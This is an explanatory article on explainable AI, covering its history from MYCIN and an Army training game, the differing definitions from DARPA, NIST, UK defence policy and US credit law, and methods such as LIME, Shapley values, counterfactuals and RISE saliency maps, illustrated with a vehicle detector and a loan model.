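# Explainable AI in military and civilian systems: what the term covers and why it is adopted

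## Why learned systems are hard to explain

Explainable AI (XAI) is a loose term for the methods and working practices that help people understand what an AI system does and why. Armed forces, hospitals and banks adopt it to help staff judge when to rely on a system, to find the system's faults, to check it for tampering, and to make sure that someone can answer for its decisions. People have wanted explanations from AI systems for about as long as AI has existed, but explanations became much harder to provide once engineers began training most systems on data instead of writing their rules by hand.

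### From written rules to trained numbers

In a conventional program, a programmer writes out the rules. If a bank wants software to refuse any applicant whose repayments would exceed 40 per cent of income, the programmer writes a line of code for that rule. Anyone who reads the code can find the line, ask who chose 40 per cent, and change it.

To build a learned model, engineers choose a general mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and collect examples with known answers. Training software runs an example through the formula, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over thousands or millions of examples until the errors stop falling. The engineers write only the code for this procedure, which produces the rule that the finished model applies.

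A military example of such a system is a detector that finds vehicles in aerial images and marks them for an intelligence analyst. A civilian example is a model trained on past loans, and on whether the borrowers repaid them, that scores loan applications for a bank.

Suppose the loan model works from 20 facts about each applicant, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job. In the simplest formula, the software multiplies each fact by one weight and adds up the results:

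score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

A loan officer can read this formula. A negative weight on existing debt means that debt lowers the score, and the size of the weight shows by how much if the facts are on comparable scales. Suppose the bank replaces the formula with a small neural network that has two intermediate layers of 100 units each. Every unit computes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before it and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as turning any negative sum into zero. The model now has 12,301 weights. Debt enters through 100 of them, and the effect of each depends on the applicant's other 19 facts, because those facts help determine which sums are negative and get set to zero.

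The vehicle detector is far larger. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels supplies three million input numbers, none of which means anything alone, and image models commonly have tens of millions of weights. Large language models have billions. An engineer can print every one of these numbers and log every multiplication that led to a particular alarm, but the printout will not mention wheels, outlines or shadows. People call such a model a black box because they can see its outputs, but even its builders cannot follow its workings.

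Training adds to the difficulty because it scores only a system's answers, not how it reaches them. If most of the trucks in the training images were on tarmac, a detector that responded to tarmac would do well in training, and nobody would discover its reliance on tarmac by looking at its weights.

Some learned models are easy to read. A decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions that software derives from data, can be short enough to print on a page. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), an article on the US defence agency's research, describes a trade-off in which the most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, are often the least explainable, while decision trees are among the most explainable and least accurate. Its graph of this trade-off is an illustration and is not based on measurements. *Explainable AI applications in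 the Medical Domain* (Prentzas, Kakas and Pattichis, 2023) describes the trade-off as historical and points to newer models that combine high performance with a readable structure. The analyst's detector is still very likely to be opaque, because the methods in wide use for images are deep networks, but the bank has more choice.

### Explanation before deep learning

Early AI systems that gave expert advice ran on written rules, and their builders could make them print the steps of their reasoning. The best-documented case is MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections. Under one of its rules, if an organism was gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that it was *Neisseria*.

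*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN turned such rules into explanations. The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could establish something about its identity, then the facts those rules required, and so on. It asked the physician for any fact that only the physician could supply. It recorded every goal and rule in a tree. When a physician typed WHY in response to a question, the program moved one step up the tree and printed the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW led down the tree to the grounds for an earlier conclusion.

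In one printed session, the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that it is trying to determine the organism's broad category. It then lists three facts already established about the organism and gives the rule that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. When the physician types WHY again, the program states the next goal up, which is to identify the exact organism. When the physician asks HOW it established that the organism is gram-negative, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician answered earlier.

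The team could do this with little effort because it had built all the rules from a library of 60 basic components, each with an English template. The sentence on the screen was therefore a translation of the rule the program was running. An explanation of a neural network has to be constructed separately from the computation, so it is not guaranteed to match what the network computes.

Explanation in MYCIN began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own retrospective, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question. For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a computer consultant,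 on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its advice scored highest, at 1.42, while the demand that it never make a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45. The sample leaned towards physicians interested in the subject, since 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing and only 41 per cent of the others approached returned the questionnaire. Most of the respondents had also never used such a system.

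The traces often explained too little, as William Clancey found when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was that a physician should not prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out that the rule did not include the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A student who typed WHY would see the rule again, or the goal above it, but not the medical reason. The order of the program's questions was just as hard to justify, because it often depended on the order in which somebody had entered the rules and not on medicine.

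Swartout argued in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) that a translation of the code can tell a user what a program did but not show that it was reasonable, because programmers use the justifying knowledge when writing the program but leave it out of the code. It is less certain how much this hurt the systems in practice. Prentzas and colleagues hold that practitioners rejected most medical expert systems because they lacked acceptable explanations, whereas Gunning and Aha also blame the systems' brittleness in real conditions. Physicians might well have rejected a brittle program even if its explanations were good.

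### The Army training game that supplied the name

The term "explainable AI" came from a military project. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes Full Spectrum Command, a computer game in which US Army captains practised commanding a light infantry company of about 120 simulated soldiers. *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) states that the 2004 team coined the term. Van Lent also co-wrote the 2006 paper, so this is partly a claim about his own work, but Prentzas and colleagues, who had no part in the project, also trace the term to the 2004 paper.

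When a captain in the game gave a platoon an order such as "clear building", the software split it into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building, then into floors, rooms and movements for individual soldiers. The game's designers worried that a captain might not recognise the order in what the soldiers did, and might conclude that orders had no effect or blame the software for a failed mission. They therefore had the game log its decisions, which produced thousands or tens of thousands of records per mission. During the review after the exercise, the captain could replay the mission, click on a soldier and choose from a menu of five questions about the platoon's task, progress, organisation, strength and ammunition.

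Programmers wrote everything in this system by hand, including the breakdown of each task, and it had the same limit that Clancey had found in medicine. The game could report that a squad was securing the perimeter before the assault, but it could not explain to a trainee why soldiers should do things in that order, because the programmers had stored the sequence without the reason. There is also no evidence that the explanations helped anyone learn. When the Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, 60 per cent of the soldiers rated its training value as high, but the results did not cover the explanation feature.

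### What changed after 2012

In 2012 a deep neural network (one with many layers) won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in the following years trained networks displaced hand-built methods in vision, speech and translation. Interest in explaining AI grew after some delay. Prentzas and colleagues searched the Scopus database for papers on explainability in AI and found 2,285 published up to October 2022, close to a third of them medical. Nearly as many were published in 2022 as in all earlier years combined.

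MYCIN's rule about tetracycline lacked a justification, but a physician had supplied the rule, and a colleague could ask the physician for one. Asking did not always help, because physicians, Clancey noticed, very often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. No expert ever held the rule that the vehicle detector's weights implement, so there is nobody to ask about it, and a complete trace of the detector's arithmetic has no steps that correspond to a reason. Anyone explaining the detector must first find out what its rule is before discussing whether the rule is sensible.

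### Who asks, and what they ask

Gunning and Aha focus on the end user who depends on a system's output. In their example, which is close to the detector above, an analyst receives an image labeled "two trucks performing a loading activity", knows that such systems often raise false alarms, and has to decide whether to report the activity. They list six questions such a user would ask the system: why it did that, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. The first two concern the image on the screen, but explaining a single output cannot answer the other four, which concern the system's record and limits.

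Other people need explanations for other reasons. Core and colleagues describe a tester who must check that a simulated rifleman consults the rules of engagement before firing. Without explanations, the tester has to watch run after run until the rifleman happens to fire when the rules forbid it. With an explanation of a single shot, the tester can see whether the check was part of the decision. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* observes that physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a program's advice, and so must understand the grounds for it. The same holds for a commander who sends out a patrol because of what the detector marked. The person affected by a decision may never see the system, and Prentzas and colleagues note that a decision without reasons gives that person nothing to contest.

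| Who asks | About the vehicle detector | About the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | What in this image set off the false alarm, and what data would cure it? | Why did scores shift after the last round of training? |
| Testers | In what terrain, light or weather does it miss vehicles? | For which kinds of applicant is it least accurate? |
| Operators | Why did it mark this shape, and should I report it? | What lowered this score, and should I overrule it? |
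| Commanders and managers | How far can the unit rely on it in the next mission? | Which loans may it decide without a loan officer? |
| Auditors | Which version was running, and who approved it for use? | Does it treat applicants as the law requires? |
| People affected | Why did they take my vehicle for a military one? | Why did the bank refuse me, and what would change the answer? |

These interests can conflict, as they did in the Army's training game. Early versions let captains question squads and four-man fire teams as well as platoons. Van Lent and colleagues removed the questions to squads and fire teams, partly to keep captains' attention on the platoons they would command, and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Such answers were a distraction for trainees and perhaps a bad lesson, but a tester would have wanted to see them.

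## What "explainable AI" means and what it is confused with

Official definitions of explainable AI differ because different people ask different questions of a system. The definitions also overlap with those of related terms, such as interpretability and transparency, which many writers treat as synonyms.

### Four definitions

DARPA defines explainable AI, according to Gunning and Aha, as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted people to understand systems through effective explanations, and because its researchers meant to draw on the psychology of explanation. An engineer therefore cannot show that a system meets the definition by examining the model alone. Gunning and Aha hold that researchers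 must measure an explanation's effect on people, including whether they predict the system correctly and do their own work better. The definition leaves out people who never use the system, such as a refused applicant. It also does not require the rationale a system gives to be the one that produced its output.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that develops measurement methods, cast its net wider. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out NIST's principles:

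- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
- **Meaningful:** the people it is meant for can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation Accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- **Knowledge Limits:** the system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

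The Explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a false or unintelligible explanation would satisfy it. The other principles require explanations to be true and intelligible. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. For example, a detector can correctly identify a truck but give a false account of how it did so. They illustrate the Knowledge Limits principle with a program that classifies birds. The program should answer that it can find no bird if it is shown an apple, and that the image is too poor to identify the species if it is shown a blurred bird.

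NIST counts documentation and information about training data as part of a system's "process", so a manual can count as an explanation. According to Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020), the earlier draft required evidence or reasons for all of a system's outputs. Under the final wording, a developer can satisfy the Explanation principle by explaining the process without explaining any individual output.

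In June 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence adopted "Understanding" as one of its ethical principles for AI. *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development*, a discussion guide for defence project teams, quotes the principle, which begins, "AI-enabled systems, and their outputs, must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals". Designers must build systems in ways that make this understanding possible, and the ministry must train its staff. Where a system is a black box, the ministry must be able to audit either the system or its outputs to the satisfaction of those formally responsible. It could therefore accept a detector that nobody can explain, if auditors can check its results well enough. The policy does not specify how much understanding is "appropriate", and the guide lists that as a question for teams to discuss. A cover note to the ministry's *Dependable Artificial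 Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive that puts the principles into practice, describes the directive as in many ways an ideal end state, since many of the supporting tools are still in development.

US credit law provides a civilian counterpart, and it applies to learned loan models as it does to loan officers. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) quotes the rules, which require a lender that refuses an application to disclose the principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to describe how the model combined those factors, how often the model errs or how it will treat the next applicant.

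| | DARPA | NIST | British defence policy | US credit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | Outputs, strengths and weaknesses, future behaviour | Outputs, processes or both | The system and its outputs | A refusal of credit |
| Who has to understand it | The end user | The intended audience | "Relevant individuals", from developers to decision-makers | The applicant |
| Must it match what the system did? | Not stated | Yes | Not stated, but auditors must be able to check the system or its outputs | Yes, as to the factors scored |
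| Can documents or training count? | Not mentioned | Documents can | Both can | A statement of reasons is enough |

### Interpretability

Interpretability is how far a person can follow a model's workings. A short decision tree is interpretable but a deep network is not, although an engineer can compute an explanation of the network's output afterwards, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, similarly calls a model interpretable if its builders have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what is known about the subject. She calls a model explainable if it is a black box and someone has built a second model to explain it.

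Broniatowski quotes Rudin's definition but distinguishes explanation from interpretation differently. For him, an explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, and an interpretation conveys what the output means for a decision. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. He bases the distinction on psychological research finding that people decide mainly from the gist of information and differ in how much detail they want.

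The two usages are nearly opposite. Rudin uses "interpretable" to refer to the mechanism, while Broniatowski uses it to refer to the meaning. A procurement officer who wrote "the system must be interpretable" into a contract could therefore receive either a readable model or a clear display on top of an unreadable one. NIST's principles include both under "explainable", with Explanation Accuracy covering the mechanism and Meaningful covering the meaning.

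### Where the neighbouring terms come apart

Policy documents generally use "transparency" to mean the disclosure of facts about a system, such as its data, design and limits. Some developers publish every weight of their large language models, so anyone can download and run them. This is about as much as a developer can disclose about a finished model, but nobody can follow how such a model arrives at a sentence.

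Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three things a person might understand about how a model works, but confusingly calls all three "transparency". A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The small loan network described earlier has 12,301 weights. At ten seconds per weight, a clerk would need about 34 hours to score one applicant, and the score would still come without a reason. Size can matter more than the type of model. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or a linear formula with very many inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

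A model is *decomposable* if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Those meanings can still mislead. For example, in a formula for flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. Publishing a model's weights does not make it decomposable or algorithmically transparent.

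An organisation can also understand a system but keep its workings secret from outsiders. For example, a bank's managers may fully understand a one-page scoring formula and not disclose it to applicants. British defence policy similarly holds that absolute transparency about every system is neither desirable nor practicable, but still requires operators to understand the systems they use.

Traceability means having records that let a reviewer reconstruct how a system was built and what it did. A log might show that a certain version of the vehicle detector marked a shape at 06:14 and that a named sergeant approved the report. The log would help an inquiry establish responsibility, but it would contain no information about why the detector marked that shape.

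Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output, and a fluent explanation can lack it entirely. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses moves in a game and a second, trained to reproduce human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. The second model's explanations may sound like a good player's reasons even if they don't describe how the first model chose its moves. Such a system satisfies NIST's Explanation and Meaningful principles but may fail its Explanation Accuracy principle.

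A rationale of this kind can still be a sound justification, meaning a reason to think the output is correct. Suppose the vehicle detector reports a truck and an attached text generator adds "wheels and a cargo bed". The analyst sees both in the picture, which is a good reason to report a truck. But if the detector responded to the tarmac, the text is false as an explanation, and the analyst will wrongly expect the detector to find trucks parked on grass. The faithful explanation, "tarmac", would give the analyst no reason to believe there is a truck, but it would show an engineer what to repair. People also offer justifications that are not explanations. Lipton cites work on hiring and college admissions in which praise for "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

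Predictability differs from all of these, because a person can understand a mechanism completely and still be surprised by what it does. A small ground vehicle whose only rule is to steer away from the nearest obstacle would cross an open depot smoothly. In a narrow alley, every turn away from one wall would bring it closer to the other, and it might swing from side to side until it stopped making progress. An engineer could explain each turn afterwards, but an operator who had seen the vehicle only in the depot would not have foreseen the result.

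Lipton's documented case is the credit score. The US company FICO used logistic regression, which combines weighted inputs much as a linear formula does, and cited interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits without changing their spending. Anyone with the formula can compute the new score, but it may no longer predict repayment as well, because the borrower's ability to repay has not changed. Armed forces care about this kind of failure because opponents adapt too. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a white paper for the European Defence Agency by Monogioudis, Costa Giraldo and colleagues (2025), lists predictable operation in complex and changing environments as a mark of trustworthy military AI. DARPA includes predictability in explainability itself by requiring that a system convey how it will behave.

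People may rely on something opaque because it has a long record of accuracy, as handlers do with mine-detection dogs. They judge the dogs by how they perform in tests, and nobody expects an account of how a dog recognises explosives. Lipton accepts that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretability adds nothing. He adds that people may also care about which cases a model gets wrong. A unit loses nothing by handing truck detection to a model that misses only the camouflaged trucks analysts also miss, but supervision is worth keeping if the model misses trucks any analyst would see. Testers can find out which trucks it misses by sorting its errors, without explaining any outputs, but their results hold only for the conditions they tested.

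The definitions differ on how to treat such an instrument. British policy could allow it on the basis of an audit of its outputs, and Phillips and colleagues accept that some AI systems need no explanation. The US credit rule makes no exception for accurate models. A good record helps a bank decide whether to use a model, but a refused applicant cannot learn from it which factors counted.

### Several aims under one word

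Lipton traced much of the confusion to researchers' different reasons for wanting interpretability. He found that some wanted to be able to trust a model. Others wanted clues to causes in the world, as when a regression that links smoking with lung cancer suggests a hypothesis to test. Some wanted assurance that a model would still work in new conditions, and others wanted to give decision-makers more information or to check that decisions were fair.

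An explanation that meets one of these aims may not meet another. A diagnostic model can help a doctor by showing similar past cases, even if they reveal nothing about how the model works internally. Similar cases would be of little use to a defendant who suspects that a model rated him more likely to reoffend because of his race. Lipton argues that an explanation for such a defendant has to rest on claims that could be proved false, and has to come with a way to change the decision if they are.

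In his account, people with any of these aims ask for interpretability because they care about something that the usual measures of a model omit. Those measures compare predictions with known answers. An employer who uses a model to select staff wants productive workers, but also wants to act ethically and within the law, and no one can easily write those goals into a score.

Lipton uses this to question the common belief that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. The training of linear models is certainly better understood, but to match a deep network's accuracy they often need heavily processed inputs that mean little to a reader, whereas the network can work from nearly raw data. Linear models therefore have more algorithmic transparency but may not be more decomposable. He concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should define the term, and that anyone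 who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its purpose and give evidence that the explanation serves it.

### Whether the term is too loose

Few have followed that advice. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers often use explainability, interpretability and transparency interchangeably and lack a shared working definition. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, also found that researchers do not separate the terms.

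The term's looseness has advantages. A commander, a lawyer and an engineer can all support a programme for "explainable AI" without first agreeing on whose questions it should answer. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019), a survey from the US defence research centre MIT Lincoln Laboratory, places the explanation of outputs under "robust or trusted AI", together with performance metrics, verification, security and policy. This broad grouping suits a defence ministry, which has to fund and coordinate all of that work. Phillips and colleagues chose a "deliberately broad" definition of explanation to fit a wide range of uses. They treat the words "Tornado Warning" as a simple explanation of the instruction to take action, and more detail might slow people down.

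These differences in definition cause problems when somebody makes a claim about a particular product. Suppose a company sells the vehicle detector as explainable because it draws a saliency map, a heat map over the image that highlights the areas said to have influenced the output. Under NIST's Explanation principle alone, the claim holds even if the map is wrong. An officer thinking of DARPA's definition may assume the maps have been tested on analysts, and a lawyer may assume they would serve as evidence in an inquiry. Neither can prove the company wrong, because "explainable" has no set criterion for failure.

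Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, building methods before deciding what they should achieve. They want researchers to define what they are explaining and to whom, state what properties the explanation must have, and test for them. Their example to follow is the counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change to the input that would alter the output. A bank might tell a loan applicant that it would have approved her had her debt been £2,000 lower, and anyone with access to the model can check that claim. They add that being faithful to the model is seldom enough to make an explanation useful. An applicant gains nothing from learning that the model would have approved her if she were younger. A heat map may correctly highlight a breast lesion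 that the radiologist has already found, yet not help with the diagnosis.

To support their case, the researchers used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 77 per cent as proposing a new method, but only 11 per cent as formally defining an explainability objective and 11 per cent as including a user study. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent. Errors at that rate could distort the 11 per cent figures, but would be unlikely to explain the gap between them and the 77 per cent.

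They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while ten cited rigorous research behind it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves give the best reply. Engineers built deep learning by trial and error, and the theory still lags behind, so agreement on explanation might also emerge from practice. Their own survey lends this some support, since 26 of the 34 respondents said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. They answer that explanation research lacks the clear signal of progress that deep learning had, where predictions on shared tests kept improving. They also caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond,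 and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanation tools they had misunderstood.

This answer is persuasive about the missing signal, but researchers can get one without a general definition of explanation. They can plant a known fault in a model and count how many engineers find it with and without a given tool. Moshkovitz and colleagues come close to accepting this when they reject a single universal benchmark and ask for tests tied to particular tasks and users. They also want work on new methods to continue. On that reading, "explainable AI" can remain the name of a broad agenda, provided that each claim is specific enough to be proved wrong. The buyer of the vehicle detector could keep "explainable" in the contract's title and require that analysts who see the heat maps reject a stated share of the false alarms that analysts without them report.

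## Technical methods of explanation

A bank can explain its loan decisions by building a model that its staff can understand, or by using a model they cannot understand and computing explanations of its outputs afterwards. A military unit that buys a vehicle detector usually has only the second option, and often lacks access to the detector's weights.

### Models readable by design

A rule list is a learned model that a loan officer can read in a minute. Software searches past loans for conditions that separate borrowers who repaid from borrowers who defaulted, and arranges those conditions in order. In a falling rule list, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, include among the readable kinds of model, the risk drops with each step down the list. An invented example for the bank might run as follows:

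1. If the applicant missed two or more payments last year, the risk of default is 34 per cent.
2. Otherwise, if repayments would take more than 40 per cent of income, the risk is 19 per cent.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has held the current job for less than a year, the risk is 9 per cent.
4. Otherwise, the risk is 3 per cent.

If the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 15 per cent, an applicant with a clean payment record whose repayments would take 45 per cent of her income is refused under the second rule. The loan officer can give her that rule as the reason, and the explanation is certain to be faithful because the rule is the model's entire calculation for her case. It still lacks the kind of justification that Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules. The software chose 40 per cent because that figure divided past borrowers well, and the list doesn't show that it is a sensible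 limit. But the bank's staff can see the figure and dispute it.

A rule list becomes unreadable as it grows, like the very long formulas that Lipton describes. The three-hundredth rule applies to an applicant only if the 299 earlier conditions were false, and nobody can keep all of those in mind. The bank would also have to test on its own loans whether a short list predicts repayment as well as the network does.

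### LIME's local approximation

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for models that nobody can read. It only requires running the model and seeing the output. LIME looks for a simple formula that approximates the model's score for small changes to one input, such as one person's loan application. Such a formula may come close even if the score varies in a complicated way across the full range of applicants.

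To explain one score, the software makes several thousand altered copies of the application, each with a random selection of facts blanked out. It runs the network on every copy and records the scores. It then gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the real application, and fits a short linear formula to the weighted results. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the formula g that minimises

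L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here f is the network and x is the real application. Each z is an altered copy, and z′ is the same copy written as a row of ones and zeros that marks which facts remain. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), so it falls as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, at a rate set by σ. L is the sum of the short formula's squared errors, weighted by πₓ(z) so that copies closest to the real application count most. Ω penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of inputs in the formula.

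LIME removes words from text and greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels in images. In one demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was 94 per cent accurate on messages not used in training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

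The time needed to explain an output depends on how long the model takes to run. Using 5,000 altered copies of the input, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one output of a 1,000-tree model on a laptop in under three seconds, while an image network took about ten minutes.

LIME explains a model's prediction by blanking out pieces of the input and fitting a linear formula to the model's responses. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges two ways this can fail. First, the pieces may not capture what the model is responding to. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch of the picture accounts for the label, because the tone is everywhere. Second, the model may be so nonlinear, even near the case in question, that no linear formula fits. The software can measure how badly the formula fits and report that to the user.

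*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, describes the method as fairly robust to randomness in the altered copies of the input it samples, because it weights each copy by its similarity to the original. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats the random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A loan officer can test for this uncertainty by running LIME twice on the same application and comparing the coefficients.

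### Shapley values

LIME's result also depends on σ, and nothing in the loan problem determines the right value. Shapley values avoid that setting by using a fixed rule for dividing credit. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 for games in which several players win something together. In the loan case, the facts in the application take the place of the players and the score takes the place of the winnings. The credit for fact i is

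φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The formula adds the facts one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in the network's score when fact i is added. The sum runs over every set S of facts that does not contain i. The total number of facts is n, and v(S) is the network's score when it has only the facts in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the score when i is added to S.

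An invented application contains two facts, income and debt. To leave a fact out, the software substitutes the average applicant's figure. The network scores the application 50 with neither fact, 62 with income only, 46 with debt only and 54 with both.

| Order in which the facts arrive | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 62 − 50 = +12 | 54 − 62 = −8 |
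| Debt, then income | 54 − 46 = +8 | 46 − 50 = −4 |
| Average | +10 | −6 |

Income receives +10 and debt −6, which add up to 4, the difference between the applicant's score of 54 and the starting score of 50. Shapley credits always add up to this difference. A fact that never changes the score gets zero, and two facts that always make the same difference get the same credit. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets these three conditions and a fourth, that a fact's credit for the sum of two scores equals the sum of its credits for each score.

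LIME instead fits a formula to the same four scores. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula starts at 51, adds 10 for income and subtracts 6 for debt. These credits match Shapley's, but the formula gives the real application 55 instead of 54. If the real application has a weight of 1, each copy with one fact missing a weight of ½, and the copy with both missing a weight of ¼, the credits become +9.3 and −6.7. Both pairs are valid for their weighting, but a loan officer who sees only "debt: −6.7" cannot tell which weighting was used.

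Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the network has to score every possible set of facts, and the bank's 20 facts form 1,048,576 sets. Programs such as SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, therefore approximate the values.

The result also depends on what replaces a missing fact. If the bank compared the applicant with the average approved borrower instead of the average applicant, the starting score and both credits could change even though the network stayed the same. Substitution can also create unrealistic applicants, such as a 19-year-old with the average applicant's 11 years in the job, and the network's scores for them may mean very little.

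### Counterfactual explanations

Applicants can mistake an attribution for advice. A refused applicant who learns that her debt counted for −6 might expect to gain 6 points by reducing it to the average. In the example above, she would gain 8, going from 54 to 62, because her income would stay the same. The −6 is an average that includes a case in which the network was not given her income.

A counterfactual explanation, which names the smallest change that would alter the output, suits her question better. If x is the real application and the pass mark is 60, the software searches for the altered application x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to the score f(x′) ≥ 60.

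Suppose the applicant owes £16,000. The software lowers her debt in steps of £500, keeps everything else fixed and runs the network each time. On the tenth step, at £11,000, the score reaches the 60 needed for approval. The bank can then tell her that it would have approved the loan had her debt been £5,000 lower, which takes only two runs of the network to check.

The search may turn up other answers, such as an income £9,000 higher. Which change is "smaller" depends on how the bank chooses to weigh a pound of income against a pound of debt in d. A sensible measure would reflect how hard each change is for an applicant to make, and would rule out changes to her age. The explanation also holds only for this network and this application. If the applicant clears the debt by emptying a savings account that the network also considers, or if the bank retrains the network before she reapplies,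 she may make the suggested change and still be refused.

### Saliency by masking

An analyst who wants to know why the detector marked a truck can cover parts of the image and see whether the mark survives. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this into a method, with partial funding from DARPA's explainable AI programme. The software covers random parts of the image thousands of times, records the model's score for each covered version, and gives each pixel the average score of the versions in which that pixel stayed visible:

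S(λ) ≈ [1 / (N · E[M])] · Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

I is the image and Mᵢ is the i-th of N masks, each a grid of numbers between 0 (covered) and 1 (visible). ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) is the model's score for the masked image. Mᵢ(λ) is the mask's value at pixel λ, and E[M] is the average visibility of a pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) restates the formula as the mean prediction when a given pixel is included.

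For example, suppose the detector's score for "truck" is 0.9 when both the truck and the tarmac under it are visible, 0.3 with only the truck, 0.8 with only the tarmac and 0.1 with neither. The truck's pixels get 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. The tarmac's pixels get 0.85, the average of 0.9 and 0.8. A strip of sky that has no effect on the score still gets about 0.53, the average of all four, so the analyst should look at differences across the map and ignore the absolute values.

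To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues draw a coarse random pattern of 7 by 7 cells, enlarge it with soft edges to the size of the image, and shift it by a random distance. They avoid covering pixels one by one because a slight change to scattered pixels can distort a network's score. Even 49 cells allow about 563 trillion patterns, so the software can only try a sample. They used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. Each mask requires one run of the model, and using too few makes the map noisy.

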